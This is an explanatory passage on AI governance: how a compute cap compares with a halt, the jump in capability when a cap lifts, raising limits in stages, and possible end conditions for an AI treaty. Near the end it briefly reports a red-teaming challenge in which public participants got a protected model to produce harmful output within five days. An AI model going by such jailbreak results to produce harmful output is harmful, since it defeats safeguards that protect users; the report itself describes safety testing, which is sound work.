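Investors' response would probably matter more. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI, and investors would have much less reason to keep increasing it during a halt than under a cap. If a halt made the supply of chips grow half as fast, the first training run afterward could use only 1.7 times as many operations as Astra's, compared with three times after a cap.

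AI would probably reach a higher level after a cap than after a halt, because of product revenue and the investment it attracts. The jump when the cap was lifted would not necessarily be larger, because customers would already have been using models built with the better methods. A halt would also leave companies with some spare chips. A company that had moved its research chips to serving customers could move them back the day the halt ended, if it was willing to let those customers down.

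### Raising the limit in stages

Regulators could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually. In the example, chips grow by 73% a year. If regulators raised the cap at the same rate from the end of the second year, effective compute would triple each year, as it would without a limit, and AI would stay one year behind its old path. If they instead tripled the cap over one year in four equal steps, effective compute would grow about fivefold. That is faster than without a limit, but each new generation would have only about 1.5 times the effective compute of the last.

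A gradual release works only if governments stay in control of it. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap might disappear suddenly. It could expire without renewal, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival's breakthrough caused alarm.

Finke examined how eight existing treaties end, including the START treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved. Most deal only with a member that wants to leave early. Finke judges possible conditions for an AI treaty by whether they track the real risk, whether members can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

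| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
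| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | – | – | High | Medium |

Lifting the cap on a fixed date is the easiest option to agree on but the worst for overhang, because developers could have the chips, the site and the training plan ready for that day. Another option is to lift it after a period without incidents, but that would provide little evidence about models larger than any in use, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

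A condition based on safety progress tracks the risk best, and Pachocki's common limits rely on one. But such a condition is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which no tester could make a protected model produce harmful output on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to write the conditions. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the members would have to accept them. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

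Over the five years that the cap would stay at today's level, methods improving threefold a year would raise the effective compute of the largest permitted run to 3⁵, or 243, times Astra's before anyone had to decide whether to raise the limit. The deadlock rule favours the member that most wants the cap to end, because that member could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.
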